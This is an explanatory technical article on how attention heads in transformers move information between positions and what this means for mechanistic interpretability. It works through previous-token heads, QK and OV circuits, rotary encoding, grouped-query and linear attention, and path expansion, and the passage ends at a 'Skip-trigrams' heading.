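# Attention heads in transformers: how they move information and how they change interpretability

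## Layered networks, the residual stream and attention heads

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's large language models. A transformer receives its input as a sequence, such as text split into words and pieces of words, or an image split into patches. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each position in the sequence, and attention heads move information from one position to another. Large models contain thousands of attention heads.

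Research on attention heads is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computation a trained network performs from its weights and internal values. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The field developed many of its early methods on image classifiers, which have a simpler layout. In transformers, by contrast, layers add their outputs to a shared running sum, and heads move information along routes that change with every input.

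### Fully connected and convolutional networks

In a classic layered network the input passes through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. To compute a neuron's activation, the network multiplies every activation in the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero and leaves the others alone. If h₁ is the list of activations in one layer and W is the table of weights leading out of it, the next layer is

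h₂ = ReLU(W h₁).

In a fully connected network, every neuron has a weight for every neuron in the previous layer. Training sets these weights, which then stay the same for every input. Each layer receives only the output of the layer directly before it. If layer 3 of an image classifier discards an object's colour, no later layer can recover it, and for layer 9 to use the colour, layers 4 to 8 must all pass it along.

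A convolutional network keeps both properties but has far fewer connections. Its neurons sit on a grid that covers the image, with many kinds of neuron at each grid point. Each neuron depends only on a small window of the previous layer, such as a 5×5 grid of points. All neurons of one kind share one set of weights, so the network applies the same small grid of weights across the whole image. The weight in the upper left corner of a 5×5 grid connects a neuron to the point two rows up and two columns to the left, whatever the image shows.

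### How researchers read InceptionV1

Starting in 2020, a group of researchers published a detailed study of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories, in the online journal Distill. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the approach, which was to find out what individual neurons respond to and then read the weights between those neurons as the steps of an algorithm. They called a set of connected neurons, together with the weights between them, a circuit.

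Curve detectors, their best-known example, are neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. *Curve Detectors*, a longer study by the group, reports that they fire at only about 10% of the positions in an image. InceptionV1 learned these neurons even though its training rewarded only correct classification.

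Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that the neurons detect curves, several of them based on the neurons' behaviour. When the researchers optimised images to excite a curve detector, the images came out full of curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited one detector, that detector gradually stopped firing and the next one in the family started.

Other arguments come from the weights. Curve detectors depend mainly on simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers, and a 5×5 grid of weights links one early curve detector to one later one. When the two have the same orientation, strong positive weights trace a curve across the grid, with small negative or zero weights around them. A positive weight means that the early detector excites the later one when it fires at that point. The grid therefore describes a procedure for detecting a longer curve by checking for short pieces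 of curve at each point along its path. The weights along the path are negative when the two detectors have opposing orientations. The grids are slightly idealised, because InceptionV1 performs this step in two stages and the researchers multiplied the weights of the two stages together, ignoring a ReLU in between.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this reading by building a network by hand, following the algorithm they had found in the weights. Its curve neurons approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

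Some neurons are harder to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic, and they point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. They also traced a circuit in which a clean car detector passes its information to a group of neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

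Even so, in InceptionV1 the method could rely on neurons that researchers could describe and weights that always connect the same relative positions. In a transformer, the vectors that pass between layers do not consist of neurons in this sense, and no fixed grid of weights determines which positions supply information to which.

### From text to prediction

Most language models are decoder-only transformers, which predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The model first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied). Each place in the sequence is called a token position. For the token at each position, the model looks up an embedding, a learned vector that has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

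A stack of blocks then processes these vectors. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has 96 blocks. Each block consists of an attention layer, which holds several heads, followed by an MLP layer, which is a small fully connected network. The MLP layer expands the vector into a layer of neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries, applies a non-linear function to each neuron, and projects the result back to the original length. It processes each token position separately, using the same weights for all of them.

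After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Given "The capital of France is", the final vector at the position of "is" has to produce a high logit for "Paris".

### The residual stream

The vector at each token position is the residual stream. An attention or MLP layer does not replace this vector, as a layer in a classic network would. It computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. At any one position, the stream after the last block is therefore

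embedding + attention₁ + MLP₁ + attention₂ + MLP₂ + …,

where attention₁ is whatever the first attention layer added at that position, and so on. For GPT-3 the sum has 193 terms, two for each of the 96 blocks and one for the embedding. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it.

Suppose the stream has only four entries and the embedding is (2, 0, 1, 0). The first attention layer adds (0, 3, 0, 0), which makes (2, 3, 1, 0), and the first MLP layer adds (0, 0, −1, 5), which makes (2, 3, 0, 5). The MLP layer leaves the attention layer's 3 unchanged, and any later layer can pick it out by multiplying the stream by the weights (0, 1, 0, 0), however many blocks lie in between. The MLP layer also erases the 1 in the embedding by adding −1. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this kind of erasure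 in real models, where some neurons and heads seem to clear information that other layers had written.

A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. Real layers usually use subspaces, sets of directions that can involve all the entries at once, rather than single entries as in the example. A single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger stream, so two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interact. Because reading and writing are both linear, one can multiply the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a much later one. The product, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, shows to what extent the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote.

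Still, the stream carries information between far more neurons than it has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier MLP layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain about as many again. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the stream would be unusually hard to interpret, and they preferred to analyze the individual contributions that pass through it.

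The residual stream is a sum of what the layers added, but *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on a Columbia University website, points out that those additions depend on one another in non-linear ways. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream halfway through the model, the final stream does not simply change by v, because every later layer receives a different input and adds something different. So although the sum shows exactly what each layer added on one particular input, it takes an experiment to find out what the model would have done without one of those additions.

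Normalisation is a smaller complication. Before each layer reads the stream, the model rescales the vector to keep its size in a suitable range. Elhage and colleagues absorb all of this step into the neighbouring weights except one scaling factor, which varies with the input.

### Why the stream's axes have no special meaning

A researcher who wanted to repeat the InceptionV1 study would have little reason to expect a single entry of the residual stream, such as the 17th, to respond to anything in particular. Suppose we rotate the stream by replacing two entries, a and b, everywhere with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and then adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to undo the change. The model computes exactly what it did before, but with different numbers in those two entries. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis.

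In an MLP layer, by contrast, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so mixing two neurons beforehand would change the result. This makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with individual neurons, as it did in InceptionV1, although many MLP neurons in language models are also polysemantic.

Tim Dettmers had found that certain entries of the stream in trained models take values up to 20 times larger than any others, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, saw the same in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had between 20 and 60 such entries out of 1,280. When they rotated the stream of a trained model, after a small change to its normalisation, its performance barely changed, so the model can work without its original axes. They also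 trained new models with random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the unusually large entries vanished from the stream. They tentatively attribute these entries to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight individually and so treats the stored axes as special.

Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a model's activations that represent something identifiable, without assuming that each direction matches a single entry of the activation vector. One tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied this method to language models, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and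 colleagues, 2023) used it to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

### Skip connections before and after the transformer

The running sum is older than the transformer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the ResNet, a convolutional network, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its skip connections add the input of a few layers to their output. They were meant to fix a problem with plain networks, which got worse when layers were added beyond a certain depth. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a plain 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.54%, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer one. The 34-layer network also did worse on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. With skip connections, its error rate fell to 25.03%.

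The original ResNet applied a ReLU after each addition, so one unit computed x₂ = ReLU(x₁ + F(x₁)), where F is the layers that the connection skips. Each ReLU set the stream's negative entries to zero, so after a few units the stream was no longer a plain sum of the layers' outputs. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) moved the ReLU inside F, where the layers read the stream. The stream then became a true sum, except at the few units that change its dimensions, and He and colleagues could train a network of 1,001 layers with this design.

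ResNets of this later type differ from transformers mainly in how their layers read from the residual stream. A transformer layer's read is linear apart from normalisation, while these ResNets apply a ReLU when reading. The ReLU acts on each entry separately, which gives the entries a special status, and it means we can't simply multiply together the weights of two distant layers.

Some of the largest open models of 2026 have again changed how the residual stream combines layer outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them at every layer, with weights that depend partly on the input. Kimi K3 selectively retrieves the outputs of earlier layers instead of accumulating them uniformly, according to Kimi (2026). *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the general form of Kimi K3's design, which replaces the fixed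 sum of earlier outputs with a mixture that has learned weights. In both designs, each layer's contribution is still a separate term, but its weight in the total varies with the input.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. They trained a model with four parallel streams, erased two at a time and then restored one of the two. This undid between 58% and 84% of the damage on average, depending on the pair, so the streams share much of their information but are not interchangeable.

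### Attention heads

The parts described so far (the embedding, the MLP layers, the normalisation and the unembedding) process each token position separately. A model with only these parts could do no better than guess the next token from the current one. At the end of "The capital of France is", its prediction could depend only on "is". In a standard transformer, attention heads are the only parts that carry information between positions, and this is the second departure from the classic layered network. A head reads the residual stream at one or more source positions, transforms what it reads and adds the result to the stream at a destination position, so information about "France" can reach the position of "is". In a decoder-only model, a source can only be the destination itself or an earlier position. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream.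 A convolution also moves information between positions, but always over the same distances and with the same weights. A head computes new weights for every input from vectors called queries and keys, which it derives from the stream. A third set of vectors, the values, holds the content it moves.

Newer models also vary the attention layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use a more efficient substitute for standard attention called Kimi Delta Attention. The other 24 attend over the whole preceding text. In the successor, K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, those 24 layers select at most 2,048 positions for each query.

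## A previous-token head compared with a convolution

At every position, a previous-token head reads mainly from the position just before. Its behaviour is simple enough to compute by hand, and it is the closest that an attention head comes to a convolution. Elhage and colleagues found such heads in small language models. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) reports one in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google.

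### One head, step by step

Take three token positions and a residual stream with only four entries:

x₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), x₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0), x₃ = (1, 1, 0, 0).

The first two entries identify the token, and the last two are still empty. The head will fill the last two with the previous token's identity, so that later layers can read from position 3 which token was at position 2.

The head multiplies the vector at each position by two learned matrices, W_Q and W_K, to get a query and a key. A previous-token head needs information about each token's position, which these three vectors don't contain. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained add a position vector just before computing queries and keys, so this information never enters the stream. Suppose the resulting keys are k₁ = (2, 0), k₂ = (0, 2) and k₃ = (0, 0), and the query at position 3 is q₃ = (0, 2).

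The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the query and the key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the query at position 3, the scores are 0 for position 1, 4 for position 2 and 0 for position 3. Most models also divide each score by the square root of the number of entries in a key, a step the example leaves out.

A decoder-only model then applies the causal mask, which removes every source that comes after the destination. Position 3 is last, so it loses none. Position 2 loses position 3, and position 1 can read only from itself.

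Softmax turns the remaining scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the total for position 3 is 56.6, and the weights are 0.018, 0.965 and 0.018. If position 2 has the query (2, 0), it scores 4 for position 1 and 0 for itself. The full attention pattern, which we call A, is then:

| Destination | Weight on position 1 | Weight on position 2 | Weight on position 3 |
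|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | masked | masked |
| Position 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 | masked |
| Position 3 | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.018 |

Position 1 has no previous token, so all of its weight falls on itself.

So far the head has only settled where to read. What it moves comes from a third matrix, W_V, which produces a value at each position. In our head W_V picks out the first two entries of the stream, so the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The head averages them using the weights for position 3:

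r₃ = 0.018 × (1, 0) + 0.965 × (0, 1) + 0.018 × (1, 1) ≈ (0.035, 0.982).

A last matrix, W_O, puts these two numbers into entries 3 and 4. The head's output at position 3 is (0, 0, 0.035, 0.982), and adding it to the stream gives (1, 1, 0.035, 0.982). The vector still identifies its own token, and it now also holds a copy of the previous one. The copy is slightly inexact because 3.5% of the weight went to the other two positions.

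### A layer as the sum of its heads

Code libraries usually concatenate the vectors r of all heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. In most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a layer has 12 heads and each r has 64 entries, so the long vector has 768.

The first 64 columns of the large matrix only ever multiply numbers from the first head, the next 64 only those from the second, and so on. We can therefore cut the matrix into 12 blocks, one per head:

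W_O (r¹, r², …, r¹²) = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + … + W_O¹² r¹².

Each head has its own output matrix, and the layer's output is the sum of what the heads produce. McCormick (2025) argues in *Patterns and Messages* that the usual presentation is arranged to suit graphics processors and makes this hard to see. McCormick had thought of the output matrix as "recombining" the heads, which sounds more complicated than adding their outputs.

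Interpretability researchers can therefore split each attention term in the residual stream exactly into one term per head. But each head doesn't necessarily have a separate function. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found previous-token behaviour spread over several heads in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

### Where a head reads and what it moves

The steps from value to output also simplify. Write A_ij for the weight that destination i gives to source j. The output of the head at position i is

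h(x)_i = W_O (Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j) = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V x_j).

The second form follows because each A_ij is a single number, and a number can move past a matrix. The two matrices W_O and W_V now stand next to each other, and we can replace them with their product, W_OV. Elhage and colleagues write the result for all positions at once as

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x.

The tensor product symbol ⊗ means here that A and W_OV act on different sides of the data. In a table of the stream with one row per position, A mixes the rows in the same way for every column, and W_OV mixes the columns in the same way for every row. They can therefore be applied in either order. In the example, W_OV turns x₂ into (0, 0, 0, 1), and the head can apply the weight of 0.965 before or after that step. McCormick prefers to apply the weight last and calls W_OV x_j the "message" that is available from a source to any destination.

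Queries and keys disappear in the same way. The score for a pair of positions is

(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j,

so one matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, contains everything the head needs to compare two stream vectors. Elhage and colleagues call the part of the head that computes the pattern the QK circuit, and the part that determines what moves the OV circuit.

We can change one circuit without changing the other. If we reverse the sign of W_OV in the example, the head subtracts the previous token's identity from entries 3 and 4, but its attention pattern doesn't change. Similarly, two destinations that give a source the same weight receive the same vector from it, however different the destinations are. This independence holds within one head for a given stream. Both circuits read that stream, though, so a change in an earlier layer can affect both where a head reads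 and what it moves.

Both matrices also have a much lower rank than their size allows. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Everything a head moves passes through the value vector, which is far shorter than the stream, and this limits the rank of W_OV. In a model with 4,096 entries in the stream and 128 in each value, W_OV has almost 17 million entries but a rank of at most 128. The head can therefore read from at most 128 independent directions at the source and write to at most 128 at the destination. The same limit applies to W_QK because the comparison uses queries and keys of that length. In our example, W_OV is a 4×4 matrix of rank 2.

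People use the merged matrices to analyse a head, but models never build them when they run. In another post in the same series, McCormick (2025) calculates that, for a model of this size, using the merged matrix takes about 16 million multiplications per token, while using the two thin ones takes about 1 million.

### A head that follows content

The previous-token head assigned its weights by position alone. Suppose a second head has the same W_OV but uses no information about position. Its query is the first entry of the destination's vector, and its key is 4 × (first entry − second entry) of the source's vector. The first entry of x₃ is 1, so the query at position 3 is 1. Positions 1, 2 and 3 then score 4, −4 and 0, which gives weights of 0.982, 0.0003 and 0.018, so the head reads almost entirely from position 1.

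Swapping the tokens at positions 1 and 2 changes the scores to −4, 4 and 0, so the large weight moves to position 2 along with its token. The previous-token head instead keeps the same attention weights and copies a different token.

| | Weights at position 3 before the swap | Weights after the swap | Written to entries 3 and 4 before | Written after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.018, 0.965, 0.018 | 0.018, 0.965, 0.018 | 0.035, 0.982 | 0.982, 0.035 |
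| Content-driven head | 0.982, 0.0003, 0.018 | 0.0003, 0.982, 0.018 | 1.000, 0.018 | 1.000, 0.018 |

Many heads fall between the two. Elhage and colleagues mention a "previous verb" head as an example. Such a head would depend on order, since it would attend to the most recent verb, but the distance to that verb would vary from sentence to sentence.

### Heads as the taps of a convolution

A convolution along a sequence computes

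y_i = W₀ x_i + W₁ x_{i−1} + W₂ x_{i−2} + …,

with one matrix for each offset, up to the size of its window. Engineers call each of these terms a tap. If a previous-token head puts a weight of exactly 1 on the position before, its output is W_OV x_{i−1}, which is one tap of a convolution. A head fixed on the current position supplies another tap, a head fixed two positions back a third, and their sum is the whole convolution.

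Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that an attention layer with K² heads can reproduce any convolution over an image with a K×K window. The 5×5 windows of InceptionV1 would therefore take 25 heads. Their proof gives each head a target shift, such as one pixel up and two to the left, and sets every pixel's score to −α times its squared distance from the target pixel. As α grows, the weight on the target pixel approaches 1. At α = 46, the pixels next to the target have weights of around 10⁻²⁰, which are too small to make a difference in 32-bit arithmetic.

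A head can match a convolution's tap only if the tap's rank is no greater than the number of entries in the head's value. In many transformers, that number is the size of the stream divided by the number of heads, which is 64 out of 768 in the small models above. Each head in those models can therefore supply only a tap of rank 64 or less, whereas a convolution's taps can have full rank. For this reason, Cordonnier and colleagues recommend giving each head's value as many entries as the layer's output.

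A previous-token head also needs a larger score gap to keep its pattern sharp as the number of positions grows. A gap of 4 gave the previous token 96.5% of the weight with three positions. With 1,000 positions, the same gap gives it about 5%, because the 999 other terms in the softmax are small but add up. The head needs a gap of around 10 to get back to 96.5%.

A layer can also combine heads to get a previous-token pattern that none of them has alone. Suppose one head splits its weight evenly between the current and the previous position, and another reads only from the current one. Twice the first pattern minus the second is a perfect previous-token pattern, and the output matrices can supply the factors 2 and −1. More generally, Cordonnier and colleagues proved that a layer can reproduce every convolution of a given window size if and only if weighted sums of its heads' patterns can isolate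 each position in the window, again assuming that the heads have enough entries. A layer could therefore contain a convolution even if none of its heads looks like a tap.

To test whether trained networks do anything like this, Cordonnier and colleagues trained networks with six attention layers of nine heads each on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In the first version, each head could learn only the centre and width of the area it read from. The heads started at random shifts and spread out into a grid around the destination pixel. This network classified 93.8% of test images correctly, the same as a small ResNet, but needed almost six times as much computation. When the network learned its own encoding of relative position, some heads in the first two or three layers settled on single pixels at a fixed shift. In the version closest to an ordinary transformer, where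 scores also depended on content, some heads in the second and third layers read from fixed shifts, while others read from places that depended on the image. That network classified only 87.1% correctly, which the researchers attributed to its being harder to train.

They did not test sequences and said only that attention can convolve them. The heads in language models support part of the analogy. A convolution has a weight for every offset in its window, but Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one position back and none that attend two back. They suspected that models instead move information two positions by using two previous-token heads in succession.

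A single head also differs from a convolution in how it treats distance. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Translution*, point out that a convolution reads from fixed offsets and has a separate matrix for each, while an attention head selects its sources based on the input and applies the same matrices to all of them. *Convolutions and Self-Attention* (2021) similarly treats attention as a "dynamic lightweight convolution", whose weights vary with the input and are the same for every channel.

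Fan and colleagues built a layer with both advantages by giving every offset its own query, key and value matrices. An image of 14×14 patches needs 729 versions of each matrix, and they estimate that testing the layer at large scale would take 2 to 3 terabytes of memory on a single processor. They also showed a problem with adding position as a label on each patch. A small transformer of this kind, trained on handwritten digits in the centre of the image, recognised 98.5% of centred test digits but only 18.2% when the digits appeared elsewhere. A convolution avoids this problem because it applies the same taps everywhere.

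The comparison becomes more precise if we ask what matrix connects source j to destination i. In a convolution it is W_{i−j}, which depends only on the offset. In an attention layer it is

Σ_h A^h_ij W^h_OV,

summed over the heads h. If all heads are purely positional, this too is the same for every input. With a content-driven head it isn't. When we swapped the two tokens in the example, the effective weight from position 2 to position 3 grew by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, although no parameter of the head had changed.

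### Input-dependent weights in ReLU networks

One could object that classic networks also have input-dependent weights. If a neuron multiplies its input by 3, applies a ReLU and passes the result on with a weight of 2, the effective weight of this path is 6 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. For a full layer of neurons, the effective weights are W₂ D W₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. A different photograph activates different neurons and so produces a different matrix.

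The objection is correct and rules out the simple contrast between "fixed" and "input-dependent" weights. But D and A depend on the input in different ways. Each entry of D depends on one sum, which its neuron computes with fixed weights from a fixed window. The entry can switch off an existing path, but it cannot open one to a pixel outside that window. Each A_ij depends on how well the vectors at two positions match, and the source can be any position the mask allows.

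McCormick likens an attention head to a neuron in an MLP layer. The neuron compares the stream with one learned vector and, depending on the match, adds another learned vector to it. The head does nearly the same, but its two vectors come from the text. It compares the destination with W_QK x_j and, depending on the match, adds W_OV x_j. In this picture, every earlier token acts as a temporary neuron whose weights the model computes as it processes the text.

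Several convolutional layers can also move information in a way that depends on content, because neurons in one layer can suppress or pass on what the previous layer detected. But they move it in small steps, and the result is spread across many neurons. A head can move information any distance in one step, and a single number measures how strongly it connected the two positions.

### What changes for the interpreter

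Researchers studying InceptionV1 could start from neurons, but an attention head has none. Values, like the residual stream, have no privileged basis, because W_O can undo any rotation of them. Queries and keys have none either, because rotating them together leaves the attention scores unchanged, at least when the model adds position in the way described above. Elhage and colleagues therefore consider it pointless to look for "neurons" in any of these vectors.

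An attention score is harder to break down than a neuron's input. A neuron's input is a sum of contributions from the previous layer, which a researcher can rank. An attention score multiplies a query from the destination by a key from the source, so it can't be explained by either one alone. In our content-driven head, a destination whose first entry is 0 gives every source a score of 0 and reads from all of them equally, whatever their content. The number of products in a score also grows with the square of the number of terms in the stream. In GPT-3, the stream that the last attention layer reads is a sum of 191 terms, so a single score splits into 191 × 191 products, more than 36,000, if we ignore normalisation.

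Softmax then makes the weight on each source depend on the scores of all the others. If the score of position 1 in the first example rises from 0 to 4, the weight on position 2 falls from 0.965 to 0.495, even though position 2 and its match with the query have not changed. Explaining why a head gave little weight to a token may therefore require looking at a different token.

In return, the attention pattern gives the interpreter an explicit table, for every input, of which positions supplied information to which. InceptionV1 has no such table. The rows and columns are token positions, so they have a clear meaning, unlike the entries of a value vector. Singh (2026) cautions in the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* that patterns alone do not reliably identify the algorithm a model uses. But we can study the pattern separately from the rest of the head, which is linear once the pattern is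 held fixed. This makes it possible to read small models directly from their weights.

Transformers also have a counterpart to the grids of weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors. We can take a neuron in the MLP layer after an attention layer and multiply its input weights by each head's W_OV. This gives one set of weights per head, where a convolution has one set per offset. For a previous-token head, the set describes how the previous token affects the neuron. For a head that selects tokens by their content, it describes how the selected token affects the neuron, and the researcher has to find out separately which tokens the head selects.

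### Heads in current models

Most language models now use rotary position encoding instead of adding position vectors. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of transformers for language, vision and 3D data. The method divides each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. Rotating both vectors by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so the tokens' positions affect the score only through the difference between them. The rotation also leaves the length of the vectors unchanged (*Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding*, 2026).

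The score becomes x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R^{j−i} W_K x_j, where R is the rotation for one step. The head now has a different W_QK for each distance. W_OV stays the same for all distances because the model does not rotate values.

Barbero and colleagues show how this produces a previous-token head. In their construction, all keys are identical, and the query is a copy of the key, rotated to line up with the key one position back. For a pair that turns by 1 radian per token, the score at distance d is a constant times cos(d − 1). With a constant of 8.7, the scores at distances 0, 1 and 2 are 4.7, 8.7 and 4.7. This gap of 4 gives the same weights as in our worked example. At distance 7, the pair has almost completed a full turn, and the score rises back to 8.4. A head can avoid this false match by combining pairs that turn at different speeds. The previous-token head in Gemma 7B relies mainly on the fastest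 pairs. Barbero and colleagues also proved that a previous-token pattern can become as sharp as desired.

They also proved that a model without any position encoding cannot build such heads. In the first layer, for example, a word repeated at positions 1 and 2 has the same key at both, so the head must give both positions equal weight.

Rotary encoding also makes the individual entries of queries and keys somewhat meaningful again, since each pair rotates at its own speed and we can't freely mix one pair with another. In Gemma 7B, most heads have their largest query and key entries in the slowest pairs, which Barbero and colleagues suspect carry information about meaning. Values show no such pattern. Barbero and colleagues also dispute a common explanation of rotary encoding, that it makes scores fade with distance, because the expected score for random queries and keys is zero at every distance.

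Another change, grouped-query attention, makes heads less separate. Several heads share the same keys and values, but each has its own queries (*GQA*, 2023). This saves memory during generation, when a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which take a great deal of memory for long texts. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most modern language models use grouped-query attention.

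The output is still an exact sum over heads (*TransMLA*, 2025), because every head keeps its own W_Q and W_O. With 32 heads in 8 groups, a layer has 32 attention patterns and 32 OV matrices. The four heads in a group share one W_V, so they read the same directions at the source, but they can attend to different positions and write to different directions. To remove a single head, a researcher has to change its query or its output, because changing the keys or values affects the whole group.

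Hybrid models go further and replace softmax attention in some places with linear attention. Its simplest form drops the softmax and uses the score itself as the weight:

Σ_j (q_i · k_j) v_j = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q_i.

The sum in brackets on the right is a table whose size does not depend on the length of the text. The model updates this table with each token instead of storing every key and value. The weights also no longer have to sum to one, so giving one source more weight does not take weight from the others. But retrieval is less precise, because the table can keep keys fully separate only if they point in perpendicular directions, and keys with 128 entries can point in at most 128 such directions. Tan and colleagues say linear attention has trouble retrieving exact details from far back because the table's size is fixed. Newer kinds of linear attention also let old entries fade or overwrite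 them, so the effective weight between two positions also depends on the tokens in between.

Most open hybrid models, including versions of Qwen and MiniMax, switch between softmax and linear attention from layer to layer, as Kimi K3 does. Tan and colleagues at Alibaba instead chose separately for each head. They tested a small Qwen model on finding facts in long texts and found that only a few heads in any layer contributed much to the correct answer. They kept softmax attention for those heads, converted the rest to linear attention and trained the model further. With seven linear heads for every softmax head, the model matched the long-text performance of a layer-by-layer hybrid with only three linear layers for every softmax layer.

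## A one-layer model: reading heads from their weights

The matrices W_OV and W_QK describe a head in terms of the residual stream, whose individual entries have no inherent meaning. In a model with one attention layer and no MLP layers, we can multiply these matrices by the embedding and unembedding matrices so that the rows and columns of each product correspond to tokens. Elhage and colleagues did this for a model with 12 heads and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, to see how much they could learn about what each head does from the weights alone.

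### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

The simplest case is a model with no layers, which predicts the next token from the current token alone. The vector t_i represents the token at position i as a list of 50,000 numbers, with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. If W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix, the logits are W_U W_E t_i. The product W_U W_E is a table with a column for every current token and a row for every possible next token. At best, the model matches the statistics of token pairs, or bigrams, and the table then approximates the log probability of each next token given the current one.

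An attention layer adds the output of its heads to the stream before the unembedding. Multiplying out the brackets gives

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j,

or, in the tensor notation of the previous section,

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E).

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It rewrites a product that has one factor per layer as a sum that has one term per path from the tokens to the logits. With 12 heads, the sum has 13 terms, one for each head and one for the direct path that skips them.

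The first term is the direct path. Id is the identity matrix, so this path moves nothing between positions and can contribute only bigram statistics. The path does not match those statistics exactly, because the heads also predict some of them. Elhage and colleagues found that it often covers pairs that do not follow from general rules of grammar, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Each of the other terms belongs to one head. The matrix W_U W_OV^h W_E, which we can call the head's expanded OV table, has a column for every source token, listing how much each logit would change if the head put all its attention weight on that token. The attention scores expand in the same way, into t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E) t_j. The matrix in parentheses is a second table, with one score for every pair of destination and source tokens.

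These score tables leave out the terms that position adds. This matters little for most heads in the one-layer models, but a few attend mainly based on position, including one that attends to either the current or the previous token.

### Freezing the attention patterns

The weights A^h_ij in the expansion still depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues justify treating them separately with a thought experiment in which the model processes the same text twice. We record every head's attention pattern on the first run, then force the heads to use the recorded patterns on the second instead of computing them from queries and keys. The patterns are now constants, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. We can compute what each source token contributes through each head, and these contributions add up exactly to the model's output.

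The frozen model gives the right logits for the text on which we recorded the patterns, but not for other texts. The content-driven head in the previous section still wrote (1.000, 0.018) after we swapped two tokens. If we had frozen its pattern before the swap, it would have kept reading position 1 and written (0.018, 1.000).

*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) states the same limit in terms of derivatives. A small change δX in the input changes a head's output by

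A δX W_OVᵀ + δA X W_OVᵀ,

where X has one row per position. The first part is the effect of the new content under the old weights, and the second is the effect of the change in the weights. Freezing keeps only the first part. It therefore explains what a head does with the tokens it reads, and leaves open why it reads those tokens and what it would have read in a slightly different text.

### Skip-trigrams

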